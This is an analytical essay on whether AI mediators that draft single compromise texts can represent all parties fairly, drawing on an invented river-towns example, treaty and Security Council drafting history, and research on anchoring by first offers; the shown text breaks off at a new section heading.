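# Can AI mediators that draft compromise texts represent every party fairly?

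## How a mediator drafts a shared text and what fair representation means

In mediation, an outsider helps the parties to a dispute settle it. The mediator may carry messages, suggest solutions or press for one of them, but the parties "remain the final decision-makers", according to the United Nations' *The Process of Negotiation*. A party is any person, group or state whose position the agreement is supposed to represent. In large negotiations most of the argument is over wording, so a mediator can often help most by writing a single draft that takes in every party's position and that they can all then criticize. Researchers have begun to give this job to AI mediators, which use a language model to turn the parties' positions into a shared draft. Whether such a draft can represent every party fairly depends on how it is produced and on what "fairly" means.

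### The single-text procedure

In the single-text procedure, a third party writes one draft, the parties criticise it, and the third party revises it. In ordinary bargaining, by contrast, each side starts from its own proposal and makes concessions. *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text* (Simmons) credits the method to Fisher, co-author of the negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*. *Processes for Impasse Resolution* (Wagner, 1991), however, traces it through the same handbook to the international lawyer Louis Sohn. The procedure's best-known use is President Carter's mediation between Egypt and Israel at Camp David in 1978.

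*Overview of the One-Text Procedure* (Vantage Partners, 2002) tells the drafter to interview each party first and keep asking why it wants what it wants, since the reason usually leaves more room for a solution than the demand does. The drafter repeats its understanding back to the party for correction, then writes a rough draft, marked as for discussion only, with blanks for the contested figures. The drafter asks each party what would be wrong with something like this. At this stage the parties may not accept, reject or edit the draft, because conflicting edits would soon produce rival texts again. The drafter asks questions about the criticism without defending the draft, revises it, and repeats the process until time runs out or the text stops improving. Each party then says yes or no to the whole text. If the answer is no, the parties live with the consequences of having no agreement.

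This procedure lets a party criticise someone else's draft without conceding anything or looking weak, but it gives one drafter all the drafting authority. Vantage Partners advise the drafter to make no promises about the next version's wording, and they think it may be wise in bitter conflicts to begin without explaining the procedure. The United Nations guide points out that a conference can agree only on something that somebody has proposed, so a point the drafter leaves out is lost unless a critic gets it back in. Wagner adds that the parties may fix on the details of a final text too early, that the drafter has trouble knowing how much to include, and that the procedure will probably end in some kind of ultimatum, which is as easy to refuse as to accept.

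### A language model as drafter

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick is partly random, so the same input can produce different drafts, as Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) explain in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*.

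The probabilities come from training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides into two main stages. In pre-training, developers run the program over billions or trillions of examples, gathered largely from the internet, and adjust its internal connections when it predicts badly. In post-training, they refine it on selected material and reward the outputs that human raters prefer. The result is a general-purpose writing tool that can produce a fluent compromise on request. Fourie and colleagues stress that, as a result of this training, what is absent from the training text is largely absent from the output, and common phrasings are more likely to appear than rare ones. An AI mediator therefore draws on both the positions that the parties supplied and a much larger body of training text over which the parties have no control.

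The simplest AI mediator is a general chatbot that is given all the positions and asked for a compromise. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe a more elaborate design, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Participants write down their opinions, and a model drafts several candidate statements for the group. A second model, the preference predictor, estimates how each participant would rank them, and an aggregation rule, such as a voting method, uses the estimated rankings to select one. The participants comment on that statement in a critique round, and the system revises it. This follows the single-text procedure fairly closely, except that the system first chooses among many drafts, using predicted votes, before the parties read any of them.

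Other systems do only part of the job. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, built one that talks to each party separately before negotiations begin, like the interviews in the human procedure. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), the model writes a new proposal after two people have reached a deal, and both can accept or refuse it.

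### Five towns and a river

An invented case helps show the difficulty. Arden, Brill, Corran and Dunmore are upstream towns on a river, with 24,000 residents each. Eastmouth, with 4,000, lies at the mouth. The river carries 100 units of water a day in an ordinary summer and 80 in a dry one, and one summer in five is dry. Each upstream town has a permit to draw 10 units a day and wants 15. Eastmouth needs a flow of at least 50 units a day to keep seawater out of its wells. If the talks fail, the existing permits stay in force.

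| Arrangement | Each upstream town draws (ordinary / dry summer) | Eastmouth receives (ordinary / dry summer) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No agreement | 10 / 10 | 60 / 40 |
| What the upstream towns ask for | 15 / 15 | 40 / 20 |
| A possible trade | 12.5 / 7.5 | 50 / 50 |

Under the old permits, Eastmouth has water to spare in most summers and too little in the dry ones. Under the trade, the upstream towns get the spare water but cut back when the river is low. Each of them then draws an average of 11.5 units a day instead of 10, and Eastmouth never runs short. The trade is still a bad deal for Arden if losing a unit in a dry summer hurts it more than four times as much as an extra unit helps in an ordinary one, and a mediator can learn whether this is so only by asking Arden.

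Now suppose the mediator has to write an opening sentence. Here are two:

> Each of the four upstream towns needs to raise its summer draw from 10 units to 15, while Eastmouth asks for a flow of at least 50.

> Eastmouth needs a summer flow of at least 50 units, while each of the four upstream towns asks to raise its draw from 10 units to 15.

Both sentences give the same figures and include every town's position. But the first describes the upstream towns' position as a need and Eastmouth's as a request. It treats securing the higher draw as the problem the agreement has to solve, so a minimum flow in a later clause looks like a restriction on the solution. The second sentence starts from the minimum flow, so the extra water has to be justified.

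### Three meanings of fair representation

One sense of fair representation is coverage, or how fully a party's positions appear in the draft. A reader can check it by listing each party's points and looking for them in the text. The second sense is acceptance, or how far a party approves of the draft when it reads it. To measure this, somebody has to ask the party or predict its answer. The third is gain over no agreement, or how much better off a party is under the draft than if the talks fail. Negotiation theorists call that fallback the party's security point, or its BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). Wagner notes that a party should refuse any agreement that leaves it below that point.

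A draft can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose a text grants the upstream towns their 15 units, explains Eastmouth's trouble with salt in full, and adds that the upstream towns "will endeavour" to leave 50 units in the river. Its coverage is excellent, but if the upstream towns draw what the text allows, Eastmouth gets 40 units in ordinary summers and 20 in dry ones, compared with 60 and 40 under no agreement. If Eastmouth's council mistakes "will endeavour" for a guarantee, it may still vote yes, and then acceptance is high too. Acceptance measures how good a text seems to its readers, and good writing can make a text seem better than it is.

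A text can also leave a party better off while representing its position badly. This would be true for Eastmouth if the text set out only the trade, without mentioning the wells or the town's complaint that its neighbours have ignored it for years. Eastmouth might reject the text because it feels unheard or because its neighbours seem to gain more. The United Nations guide lists the second motive as a common negotiating mistake, a misapplied idea of fairness. That judgement seems a little hasty, because when several deals would benefit everyone, a party can get a better one by refusing one that is lopsided. But if Eastmouth refuses and no better deal follows, its wells will turn salty again in the next dry summer.

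Gain is the most informative of these measures when a party's fallback is known, but often it isn't. When citizens write a joint statement on the voting age, for example, no one gains or loses a resource such as water, so an outsider can check little beyond coverage and acceptance.

Coverage is also ambiguous because it may be owed in proportion to numbers or equally to each party. Suppose the draft has 500 words to divide. Eastmouth has 4% of the population, so it can claim 20 words if the mediator divides them by population. It can claim 100 if each of the five towns gets an equal share. If the mediator instead divides the words equally between the two positions, more water and a minimum flow, Eastmouth can claim 250 for the one it holds.

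Tessler and colleagues lean towards proportional representation. They write that the candidate statements should ideally mirror the distribution of minority and majority opinion in the group. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, start from equality between the sides. They define neutrality for chatbots answering political questions, but the definition also applies to mediators. They first set aside every answer that could be improved for one side without making it worse for the other. Among those that remain, the neutral answer is the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. They accept that approval in proportion to each side's size may sometimes be preferable. They argue for equality partly because it favours the smaller side, which is often also the weaker one. They acknowledge the objection that treating unequal parties equally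 can preserve the status quo.

Somebody also has to decide who counts as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest a test that represents people rather than ideas. If a text has room for *k* positions and the population is *n*, any like-minded group of at least *n*/*k* people is guaranteed representation. In the river case, with 100,000 residents and room for five positions, the threshold is 20,000 people, and Eastmouth has no guarantee until there is room for 25 positions. If the mediator counts the five towns instead of residents, the threshold is one town, so Eastmouth's position has to appear.

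Acceptance raises the same problem. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) uses two ideals, giving groups influence in proportion to their size and making the result as good as possible for the least satisfied party. Comparing average and minimum ratings is a simpler way to show why the choice of ideal matters. If the four upstream towns rate a draft 9 out of 10 and Eastmouth rates it 3, the average is 7.8. A draft that all five rate 6 has a lower average, but its minimum rating is 6 instead of 3.

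When a text needs everyone's consent, population seems to be the weaker basis for deciding how many words each party gets. Eastmouth can block the agreement whatever its population, so a draft that gives it its proportionate 20 words may be of no use to anybody. Proportion is a more natural standard for a statement that sums up the views of thousands of residents, since no single resident can block it. The strength of a veto also depends on what the party would get without an agreement. If the old permits left Eastmouth with only 20 units every summer, it would have to sign almost anything.

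### Where a tilt can enter

Fourie and colleagues split policymaking into collecting, interpreting, synthesising and drafting, and assume none is neutral. For a mediated text, it helps to separate five steps.

1. The material supplied. The upstream towns each send a long engineering report and Eastmouth sends a one-page letter. The model's training text is also material, and it may contain a great deal about irrigation and little about salt in coastal wells.
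2. The condensing. Four submissions that ask for more water reinforce one another in a summary. Eastmouth's salt problem appears once and can shrink to "some concerns about flow", or vanish.
3. The wording. This is where "need" and "ask" get handed out, and where a guarantee turns into an endeavour.
4. The choice among drafts. If no candidate statement takes Eastmouth's need seriously, no voting method can select one that does. Tessler and colleagues also warn that a preference predictor may misjudge some people more than others, for instance those who write in non-standard English, and the system then counts votes that those people would not have cast. The aggregation rule decides how one strong objection weighs against four mild preferences.
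5. The revision. Four towns send in similar criticisms and Eastmouth sends one. An AI mediator that gives weight to repetition will move the text upstream with every critique round, and one that gives extra weight to whoever objects most can overshoot the other way.

A point lost early can stay lost even if every later step is done well. If the mediator drops the salt while condensing, careful wording and a properly run vote among the candidate drafts will not restore it. Eastmouth can still raise the omission in a critique round, but that helps only if Eastmouth notices it and the mediator acts on the critique.

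## What drafters gained from writing the text in treaty and Security Council negotiations

Diplomats have worked from single drafts for decades, usually with far more than five parties. At a treaty conference, the drafter is often the chair of the negotiation, and delegates call the draft a chair's text. In the United Nations Security Council, the drafter is the penholder, the member that drafts a resolution and leads the talks on it. Chairs and penholders nearly always represent a government that cares how the negotiation ends. Their history is therefore useful evidence of how far a drafter can move a text toward its own interests when other parties still have to accept it.

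### Why states let a chair control the text

Governments want to decide for themselves, so they need a strong reason to give one person control of a negotiation. Tallberg (2002), in *The Power of the Chair in International Bargaining*, finds that reason in three problems with leaderless talks. The agenda grows too long or keeps changing. Parties hide what they would settle for and miss deals that would have suited them all. A group with no representative cannot bargain with outsiders. States therefore let a chair manage the agenda, broker compromises and speak for the group.

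Part of the agenda problem is mathematical, because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three of the river towns are choosing a new source of water. Arden prefers a reservoir to a pipeline and a pipeline to wells. Brill's order is pipeline, wells, reservoir, and Corran's is wells, reservoir, pipeline. Two of the three towns prefer the reservoir to the pipeline, two prefer the pipeline to the wells, and two prefer the wells to the reservoir, so whatever they choose, a majority would rather have something else. A chair can end this by fixing the order of the votes, but the order then determines the winner. A chair who wants the reservoir puts the pipeline against the wells first, so that the pipeline wins and then loses to the reservoir.

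Private information gives a chair similar power. In the trade from the river case, the upstream towns cut back to 7.5 units in dry summers and draw more in ordinary ones. If a unit is worth the same to them in any summer, they gain as long as their ordinary draw is above 10.625 units. Eastmouth can accept an ordinary draw of up to 12.5, though it would like to keep a margin above the 50 units it needs. A chair who has learned both limits in confidence can write 10.7 or 12.5 into the draft, and either figure is better for everyone than no agreement. By choosing the figure, the chair helps the parties find a deal and also decides how to divide the gains.

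Tallberg assumes that chairs will use this power for themselves when they can, but the expectation of neutrality and the rules both limit them. If every party has a veto, the chair can promote only drafts that all of them prefer to having no agreement. Majority voting leaves the chair more room. When the office rotates, each state gets a turn to benefit. A chair who hopes for re-election has a reason to please the group, while a permanent chair has the strongest temptation to use the power for personal gain. Close supervision would help, but it would also prevent the chair from learning what parties will say only in confidence.

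In *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union*, Tallberg tested the theory on the EU Presidency, which rotated among member states every six months. He concluded that in six negotiations between 1999 and 2002, the presiding governments both made agreement easier and steered it towards their own preferences. Most earlier writers on the Presidency had doubted this. Jean-Louis Dewost, a former head of the Council's legal service, called the office a responsibility without power. Tallberg picked cases in which the presiding government's preference lay at one end of the range, because influence is easier to detect there. Extreme preferences are also harder to realise, which makes the successes more impressive. But we can't use six chosen cases to estimate how often a chair gets its way.

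### The seabed articles, 1975 to 1977

The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982, negotiated rules for nearly every use of the oceans. Its First Committee dealt with the metal-rich nodules on the deep seabed, outside any country's waters. The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 100 developing countries, wanted a new international Authority to mine them. Industrial countries wanted guaranteed access for their own companies. Paul Engo of Cameroon, which belonged to the Group of 77, chaired the committee.

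About 140 states met in Geneva in the spring of 1975 and did not come close to a treaty. The conference president, Shirley Amerasinghe, asked the chairmen of the three main committees to each write a single text as a basis for further talks, and the delegates agreed. The texts were not binding, and the chairmen handed them out on the last day, so nobody debated them at that session (Stevenson and Oxman, 1975, *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea*).

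Engo started from a draft by Christopher Pinto of Sri Lanka, who led the committee's working group and had been looking for common ground between the two camps. According to *The Third United Nations Law of the Sea Conference* (1976), a report by private citizens who advised the American government, Engo "extensively rewrote the Pinto draft" and moved it towards the Group of 77. Stevenson and Oxman put more weight on the deadline. In their account, Pinto first wrote a draft that largely followed the developing countries' positions and then held private consultations, but he ran out of time to submit his revision.

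Small differences between Pinto's revision and Engo's text greatly changed how close the countries with reserved seats would come to having a veto in the Council, which would take many of the Authority's decisions. Engo reserved six of the Council's 36 seats for countries with large mining investments, advanced technology or heavy mineral imports, and required a majority of two-thirds plus one on important questions. If all members voted, it took twelve to block a decision, so the six would need six allies. Pinto wanted nine seats for industrialised countries and a three-quarters majority. If his Council also had 36 members and all of them voted, ten could block a decision, so the nine would need only one ally.

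Engo's Article 22 had the Authority do the mining itself. It added that the Authority "may, if it considers it appropriate", make arrangements with states or companies. The industrial countries had asked for a right of access, but under this wording the Authority could decide whether to give them access.

All this testimony comes from the American side. Stevenson led the American delegation and also sat on the subcommittee that wrote the 1976 report. Neither account shows that Engo was pursuing an aim of his own. He may have thought the developing countries' position was fairer, or that a text should follow the majority.

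The other chairmen had the same authority that spring, and the Americans found their texts largely acceptable. In the Second Committee, Galindo Pohl of El Salvador could work from a list of alternative articles and from drafts that informal groups had already negotiated. Jens Evensen, a Norwegian minister, led one of those groups. Engo's own judgement counted for more in the First Committee, probably because delegates there had agreed on much less wording that he could copy.

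The 1976 report expected the new texts to be hard to displace. It said such first drafts carry "almost a presumption of agreement unless strong objections are voiced". Psychologists would call part of this anchoring, the influence of a first wording on the final result. Delegates also turn to fine points of drafting, and large changes become harder the longer a text is under discussion.

In May 1976 the chairmen issued revised texts. Engo's seabed part moved in the opposite direction, letting states and companies mine alongside the Authority. This time the Group of 77, his own bloc, rejected it, so he was not just writing down its demands.

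Evensen tried to break the deadlock with informal consultations in Geneva early in 1977, then circulated some compromise ideas. Engo (1977), in *Statement made by Mr. P. B. Engo, Chairman of the First Committee*, thanked him warmly that May and urged delegates to stop treating the dispute as one between two blocs. Engo also wanted the Authority to be able to mine as soon as seabed activities began, and thought joint ventures might be a practical way to get it money and technology.

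Evensen then led the committee's main negotiations that session and worked out a compromise draft. In late June the conference asked Amerasinghe and the three chairmen to merge all the parts into one composite text. Amerasinghe explains in the United Nations' *Memorandum by the President of the Conference on document A/CONF.62/WP.10* (1977) that he could make suggestions, but that a committee's chairman had the last word on any subject that belonged to that committee alone. The composite text appeared in July, and its seabed articles differed from the ones Evensen had worked out.

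In the memorandum Amerasinghe compares the new articles with the 1976 text and not with Evensen's draft, so it does not settle every change that Engo made to Evensen's wording. It does identify several provisions as Engo's own work:

- He added a requirement that the Authority's contracts with states and companies must enable it to fulfil its most important function, with a specific reference to technology and money.
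- He strengthened the provisions on transferring technology to the Authority and brought the subject into the qualifications that applicants for a contract had to meet.
- He wrote a new paragraph for the case in which a later conference, called to review the temporary mining system, failed to agree on what should replace it.

The text also introduced joint arrangements as an option. Much of this matches what Engo had told delegates in May that he wanted.

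Elliot Richardson, who by then led the American delegation, objected on 20 July. He read the articles as letting the Authority demand technology and joint ventures from any company that wanted to mine. He also complained about "the lack of fair and open processes in its final preparation" (quoted editorially in the reprint of the United Nations (1977) memorandum). He recommended that the United States review its whole approach to the conference.

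Amerasinghe's memorandum contains Engo's defence. Engo meant the contract clause to address some delegates' fear that companies would get their half of the system while the Authority's half never started. He denied that the clause would automatically impose joint ventures, but conceded that some of the many references to technology might be unnecessary or misplaced. The paragraph on the review conference filled a legal gap. The rules also supported Engo, because the conference had agreed that his judgement should prevail. Amerasinghe disclaimed joint responsibility and left each chairman to answer for his own articles.

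These are reasonable grounds for the changes, but they don't answer Richardson's complaint about procedure. Engo could have asked the delegates who had negotiated with Evensen what they thought of the clauses before he added them to the text.

Delegates could still propose amendments, and they negotiated many over the next five years. But *Perspectives on U.S. Policy Toward the Law of the Sea* (Buderi and Caron, 1985) reports that by 1982 most countries were judging the treaty against the existing draft. Many delegates saw the Reagan administration's demands for changes as an attack on the premises of nine years' work. In April, 130 states adopted the treaty without the United States. In 1994 governments agreed to set aside the rules on compulsory technology transfer and production limits, which had helped to keep several industrial countries out. The Group of 77 had won those rules in the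 text, but it could gain little from them unless the countries with mining technology joined.

One of Engo's smaller choices lasted longer. In 1975 he named Jamaica in his text as the seat of the Authority because the Group of 77 favoured it. Two years later the chairmen kept the entry, with a note that Malta and Fiji had also offered to host it, although the conference had not yet discussed the question. The delegates eventually chose Jamaica, though they might have done so even if Engo had not named it, and the Authority now has its headquarters in Kingston.

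### A mediator with a stake at Camp David

Unlike Engo, who came from one of the negotiating sides, the American drafters at Camp David in September 1978 were outsiders, but they had their own interests in the outcome. President Carter wanted to keep Egypt out of the Soviet sphere of influence, protect Israel and achieve a diplomatic success. His team wrote about 23 drafts in thirteen days and showed the first one to the Israelis before the Egyptians. The final documents contained a fairly precise plan for peace between Egypt and Israel and a much vaguer one for the West Bank and Gaza, whose Palestinian residents had no delegation at the talks.

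The drafting does not fully explain the lack of firmer terms on the West Bank, since Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, was unlikely to sign them. Carter's stake in the result also helped, because it gave him reason to promise both sides American support. Tallberg notes that most scholars of mediation no longer expect mediators to be neutral, and think that those with a stake in the outcome may be the most effective.

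### Who sees a Security Council draft, and when

The Security Council has five permanent members with a veto and ten elected members who serve for two years. In the early 1990s its president, who changes every month, generally led the talks on resolutions, and all members took part. By the 2010s that role had passed to "penholders", the members that lead the drafting on a given issue. According to Security Council Report's *The Security Council and the Power of the Pen* (2026), France, Britain and the United States hold or share the pen on 34 of the Council's 45 active agenda items.

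No rule fixes the order in which members see a draft. Security Council Report outlines how a conscientious penholder might renew a peacekeeping mandate or a set of sanctions:

| Stage | Who is involved | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the official draft | Permanent members; on African subjects, often the three African members too | They may read a "pre-zero" draft and comment on it |
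| Separate meetings | Elected members | They hear the broad outlines |
| Outside consultation | The host government, countries supplying troops or police, UN officials | The penholder asks for their views |
| Circulation | All 15 members | They receive the text by email and discuss it, often line by line |
| Silence procedure | All 15 members | The revised text stands unless someone objects before a deadline |
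| Text "in blue" | All 15 members | The wording is normally final, and a vote usually follows within 24 hours |

An elected member may therefore first read the wording after the permanent members have bargained over it. The vote usually comes two or three weeks after the draft is circulated. Penholders say they want to allow enough time, but some see a long negotiation as a tactical disadvantage because other members can use it to raise awkward issues. A mandate about to expire adds pressure, since members who hold out for better wording risk leaving a mission without authority to operate.

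Resolution 2774, on the war in Ukraine, shows how much a penholder can leave out. Slovenia and the United States had been joint penholders on the political side of the war, but the United States drafted this resolution alone. It implored a swift end to the conflict but did not reaffirm Ukraine's sovereignty and territorial integrity or mention Russia's full-scale invasion. European amendments failed on 24 February 2025, and the Council adopted the resolution later that day with ten votes in favour and all five European members abstaining.

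A Security Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto, so the drafter could pass the text without European votes as long as Britain and France did not veto it. The text left out the Europeans' main points altogether. Leaving them out did not require any false or hostile statement about Ukraine, and a reader who knew nothing of the dispute might have thought the text perfectly balanced.

Security Council members who dislike a draft sometimes write their own. In 2011 the United States proposed to renew the UN force on the Golan Heights with a text that dwelt on Syria's political crisis, and Russia responded with one in the usual technical language. The Council merged the two, keeping references to events in the force's area but dropping those to the demonstrations against the Syrian government. Russia and the United States have drafted these renewals together ever since. But most of Russia's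 alternative texts on contentious subjects have failed to win enough support. Writing the text doesn't prevent a veto either. The elected members wrote three draft resolutions on Gaza in 2024 and 2025 that each won 14 of 15 votes, and the United States vetoed all three.

### Comparing speeches with resolutions

Case histories are a poor guide to how much drafters normally gain, because people tend to recount negotiations in which something unusual happened. In *Speech is silver, resolutions are gold* (2026), Andrea Knapp used 15,000 speeches on complex humanitarian emergencies between 1990 and 2019 to infer what states wanted, then measured how closely the Security Council's resolutions resembled those speeches. She checked the design through 74 interviews with diplomats. States that authored a resolution were more likely to see their preferences in it, while Council presidents had no systematic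 advantage.

Tallberg's theory treats control of procedure as a source of power, so the result for presidents, who run the meetings, is unexpected. One possible explanation is that the president's office lost much of its influence when it lost control of drafting. Another is that a president's one-month term is too short to achieve much.

Knapp's measure is cosine similarity, which represents each text as a vector (a list of numbers) and compares the directions of the two vectors. The score for vectors *a* and *b* is *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|). Here *a*·*b* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *a*. In the simplest version, the entries are word counts. If neither text repeats a word, the score is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two texts' total word counts.

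Suppose Eastmouth says in a speech, "Upstream towns must leave 50 units." A resolution that says "Upstream towns may leave 50 units" shares five of six words and scores 5/6, or 0.83. One that says "At least 50 units have to stay in the river" shares only two words and scores 2/√60, or 0.26. The second resolution gives Eastmouth what it asked for but scores much lower. Knapp measures similarity of meaning. Such methods are better at recognising paraphrases, but they can still treat "must" and "may" as similar.

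Even a perfect measure of how closely a resolution resembles a state's speeches would be weak proof of influence. A state may volunteer to draft when it already agrees with most of the Council, in which case the resolution would have resembled its speeches whoever wrote it. The same diplomats may write both the speeches and the resolution in the same vocabulary. Speakers also borrow phrases from earlier resolutions, and a speech is at best a public version of what a government wants. The comparison with presidents helps only a little, because the presidency rotates automatically while states largely decide for themselves whether to draft. Knapp's interviews make it more plausible that drafting matters, and her finding fits the case histories, but we can't tell from it how much of the resemblance is due to drafting.

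The journal published an erratum on 19 February 2026, fifteen days after the article, so the corrected version is the better source for exact estimates.

### Why parties accept a drafter, and why some refuse the job

The Council has adopted between 40 and 60 resolutions a year over the past decade, and someone has to write the first draft of each. France, Britain and the United States defend their role as drafters, or "penholders", by pointing to their staff and institutional memory. Elected members leave after two years, often before a conflict ends. A penholder also has reason to look for wording that others can support, because it gains nothing if the draft fails.

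Sharing the role of penholder, the member that leads the drafting, can help the Security Council reach agreement. Mozambique joined Britain as penholder on Central Africa in 2024 and reportedly played a key part in winning Russia's support for a Council statement, after members had failed for five years to agree on one. But Security Council Report also describes partnerships in which the permanent member does nearly all the work and the elected member is a penholder in name only.

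Some states would rather not draft. The Security Council's African members, for example, have at times preferred to advise a penholder behind the scenes. A drafter has to balance competing interests and may have to soften its own position to get a text adopted, while an adviser can keep pressing for what it wants. Drafting also takes staff that a small mission may not have. Still, China, Pakistan, South Korea and the United States all manoeuvred over the Afghanistan file in 2025, which suggests that states often do want the penholder role.

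Much of a drafter's usefulness depends on trust. Tallberg points out that a broker can find a hidden deal only if the parties reveal what they would accept, which they will do only if they expect the broker not to use it against them. Trust in a drafter can also collapse for reasons that have little to do with the draft. Mali formally rejected France as penholder in March 2023, after relations between the two governments broke down. That August, Russia vetoed a French-backed draft renewing the sanctions on Mali, and the sanctions ended.

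### The rejected plastics treaty text

In August 2025 governments met in Geneva to finish a treaty on plastic pollution. Many wanted limits on plastic production, while oil-producing states wanted the treaty to concentrate on waste. On 13 August, with the session almost over, the chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, issued a draft without production limits. He may have hoped that a bare text would be easier for everyone to accept, but countries that wanted an ambitious treaty denounced it, and Gulf states objected too. He produced another version early on 15 August, but delegates would not accept it as a basis for agreement either, and the session ended without a treaty. Vayas announced his resignation that October, and delegates met in February 2026 to elect a successor.

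Vayas had the authority to write the text, but the talks worked by consensus, so unlike the sponsor of resolution 2774, he could not go ahead without the dissatisfied parties. Countries that refused a weak treaty avoided being bound by it but were left with no treaty. Whether they were right to refuse depends on what they can get later, which nobody at the talks could know.

### Which advantages an AI drafter would share

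An AI mediator would have some of the same advantages as a chair. It would process every party's submission, while the parties might see only the resulting draft. If it asked them privately what they could accept, it would have the information that lets a chair place a deal anywhere between their limits. Its first draft would also be the starting point for every later discussion. Because it can revise a long text in minutes, an impatient organiser could give the parties even less time to read the changes than elected Council members get.

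Other advantages depend on the drafter having interests of its own. A language model does not belong to a bloc, and it has no aid to offer and no veto to threaten. Bias in its draft need not serve anyone's purpose. But the organisation running it can have interests, and its staff choose the model, write its instructions, set the deadlines and may be able to read what the parties tell it in confidence. If the upstream towns paid for the mediator and wrote its instructions, they would be in much the same position as a penholder, and Eastmouth might not realise it.

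Tallberg's ways of restraining a chair would need to be adapted for AI mediators. Rotation works because each state eventually gets its turn to benefit. If the same model handles every dispute and favours long engineering reports over one-page letters, the same sort of party loses each time. The hope of reappointment can restrain the company that sells the system, but only if customers notice the bias. The delegates who read Engo's articles in 1977 knew which bloc his country belonged to and which clauses to check first. Eastmouth would have no such clue about a language model, so it would have to check the whole draft against its own letter.

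## How a first draft shapes the text that follows

Parties can catch omissions by checking a draft against their own letters, but it is harder for them to notice that the draft has changed their idea of what is reasonable. Suppose the mediator in the river case circulates a first draft that lets each upstream town draw 12.2 units a day in an ordinary summer. Nobody has agreed to that figure, but it already has several advantages over any other.

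A first draft can anchor the parties. People who have just read "12.2" tend to land near 12.2 when they work out what would be fair. Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues describe the two usual explanations in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (2025). People may adjust away from the number but stop as soon as they reach something plausible. Or the number may bring to mind facts that fit it, so that Eastmouth's council thinks about wet summers and forgets the dry ones.

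The draft also sets the list of issues. If it has clauses on summer draws and water meters, the towns will argue about those. If it leaves out Eastmouth's complaint about years of neglect, somebody has to raise that as a new subject, perhaps when the others thought they had nearly finished.

A first draft also puts the burden of justification on whoever wants to change it. A town that prefers 11.5 has to request the change and give a reason, while the draft's 12.2 can stay without anyone defending it. Under a silence procedure like the Security Council's, a clause stands unless someone objects, even if nobody likes it.

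Finally, editing takes work, so Eastmouth's only clerk may leave in a sentence that she would never have written. A replacement would have to fit the rest of the text, and four other councils would have to read it.

The remedies differ too. A town may avoid anchoring by deciding on its target before it reads the draft, but that won't help if it has too few staff to write amendments.

### First offers in price negotiations

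*First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) began the modern experiments on first offers. In its three experiments, whichever side made the first offer, buyer or seller, got the better price, and the first offer strongly predicted the final one. But the advantage disappeared when the negotiator who received the offer focused on information inconsistent with it. That information was the opponent's alternatives to a deal in one experiment, the opponent's reservation price (the worst price they would accept) in another, and the negotiator's own target in the third.

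Petrowsky and colleagues combined 374 results from 90 studies with a total of 16,334 participants. First movers did better than second movers by 0.42 in Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual results (the standard deviation). If results follow a bell curve, a typical first mover does better than about 66% of second movers.

| Comparison | Effect (*g*) | Corrections for publication bias |
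| --- | --- | --- |
| Value won by first movers against second movers | 0.42 | Four methods gave estimates from 0.32 down to −0.13 |
| Value won with an ambitious first offer against a moderate one | 1.14 | Two methods cut it to 0.56 and 0.32 |
| Deals reached after an ambitious first offer | −0.42 | No method detected bias |
| Recipient's satisfaction after an ambitious first offer | −0.40 | One method changed it to −0.34 |

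The advantage of making the first offer looks fragile once Petrowsky and colleagues correct for publication bias, which arises when journals print striking results and researchers leave others unpublished. Three of the four corrected estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The size of the first offer matters more reliably than who makes it, but the difference in outcomes between ambitious and moderate offers depends partly on how far apart the experimenters set them.

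The advantage of going first also varies widely. The same paper estimates that the true advantage lies between −0.32 and 1.16 in 80% of settings, so in some of them it is better to wait. A seller who underestimates how much the buyer would pay may open below that amount. An opening offer can also reveal that both sides want the same thing on some issue, and the other side can then pretend that agreeing to it is a concession. A mediator's draft could similarly reveal that Eastmouth has water to spare in ordinary summers, and the upstream towns may then ask for that water without offering anything in dry ones.

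First offers had less effect when negotiations covered more than one issue. Across all the measures of value, the effect was 1.17 with one issue, 0.35 with two and 0.71 with three or more. Compromise texts nearly always cover several issues, so the two smaller figures are the better guide, though few of the studies had two issues.

Petrowsky and colleagues then ran two experiments, one on the sale of a pharmaceutical plant (1,052 people) and one on the sale of a café with several issues to negotiate (1,069 people). Everyone played the buyer against a scripted seller. For the plant, the seller opened at 21, 26, 31 or 36 million dollars, and buyers could pay at most 25 million. In both experiments, buyers made higher first counteroffers when the seller opened higher, though the effect was about a third smaller for the café.

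The buyers' final counteroffers rose too, but they are weaker evidence of anchoring. The scripted seller refused every bid below its opening price and asked for more, until the buyer met that price or had bid four times. A seller who opened at 36 million therefore kept asking for more after bids that a seller who opened at 21 million would have accepted.

After a higher opening price, the buyers reported thinking less about the plant's advantages and feeling that they had moved further from the seller's figure, which fits neither standard explanation. Anger better predicted whether they expected the talks to fail. According to Harvard Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, the negotiation scholar Max Bazerman has warned that some earlier studies left out failed talks, and that participants in experiments may be keener to agree than real negotiators. Petrowsky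 and colleagues did count failures, but only seven of the studies they combined had usable data on them, and all seven involved talks about a single issue.

A bigger obstacle to applying these numbers to mediation is that Petrowsky and colleagues deliberately excluded anchors from third parties, such as mediators. An older meta-analysis by Orr and Guthrie (2005), *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, also found that anchors had a significant effect on deals. It included some anchors that were not first offers, but it covered only 19 effects. A figure from a mediator may well cause less anger than the same figure from an opponent. If so, it could still pull the parties' estimates toward it, without much of the penalty that discourages extreme opening offers.

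### Default terms in contracts

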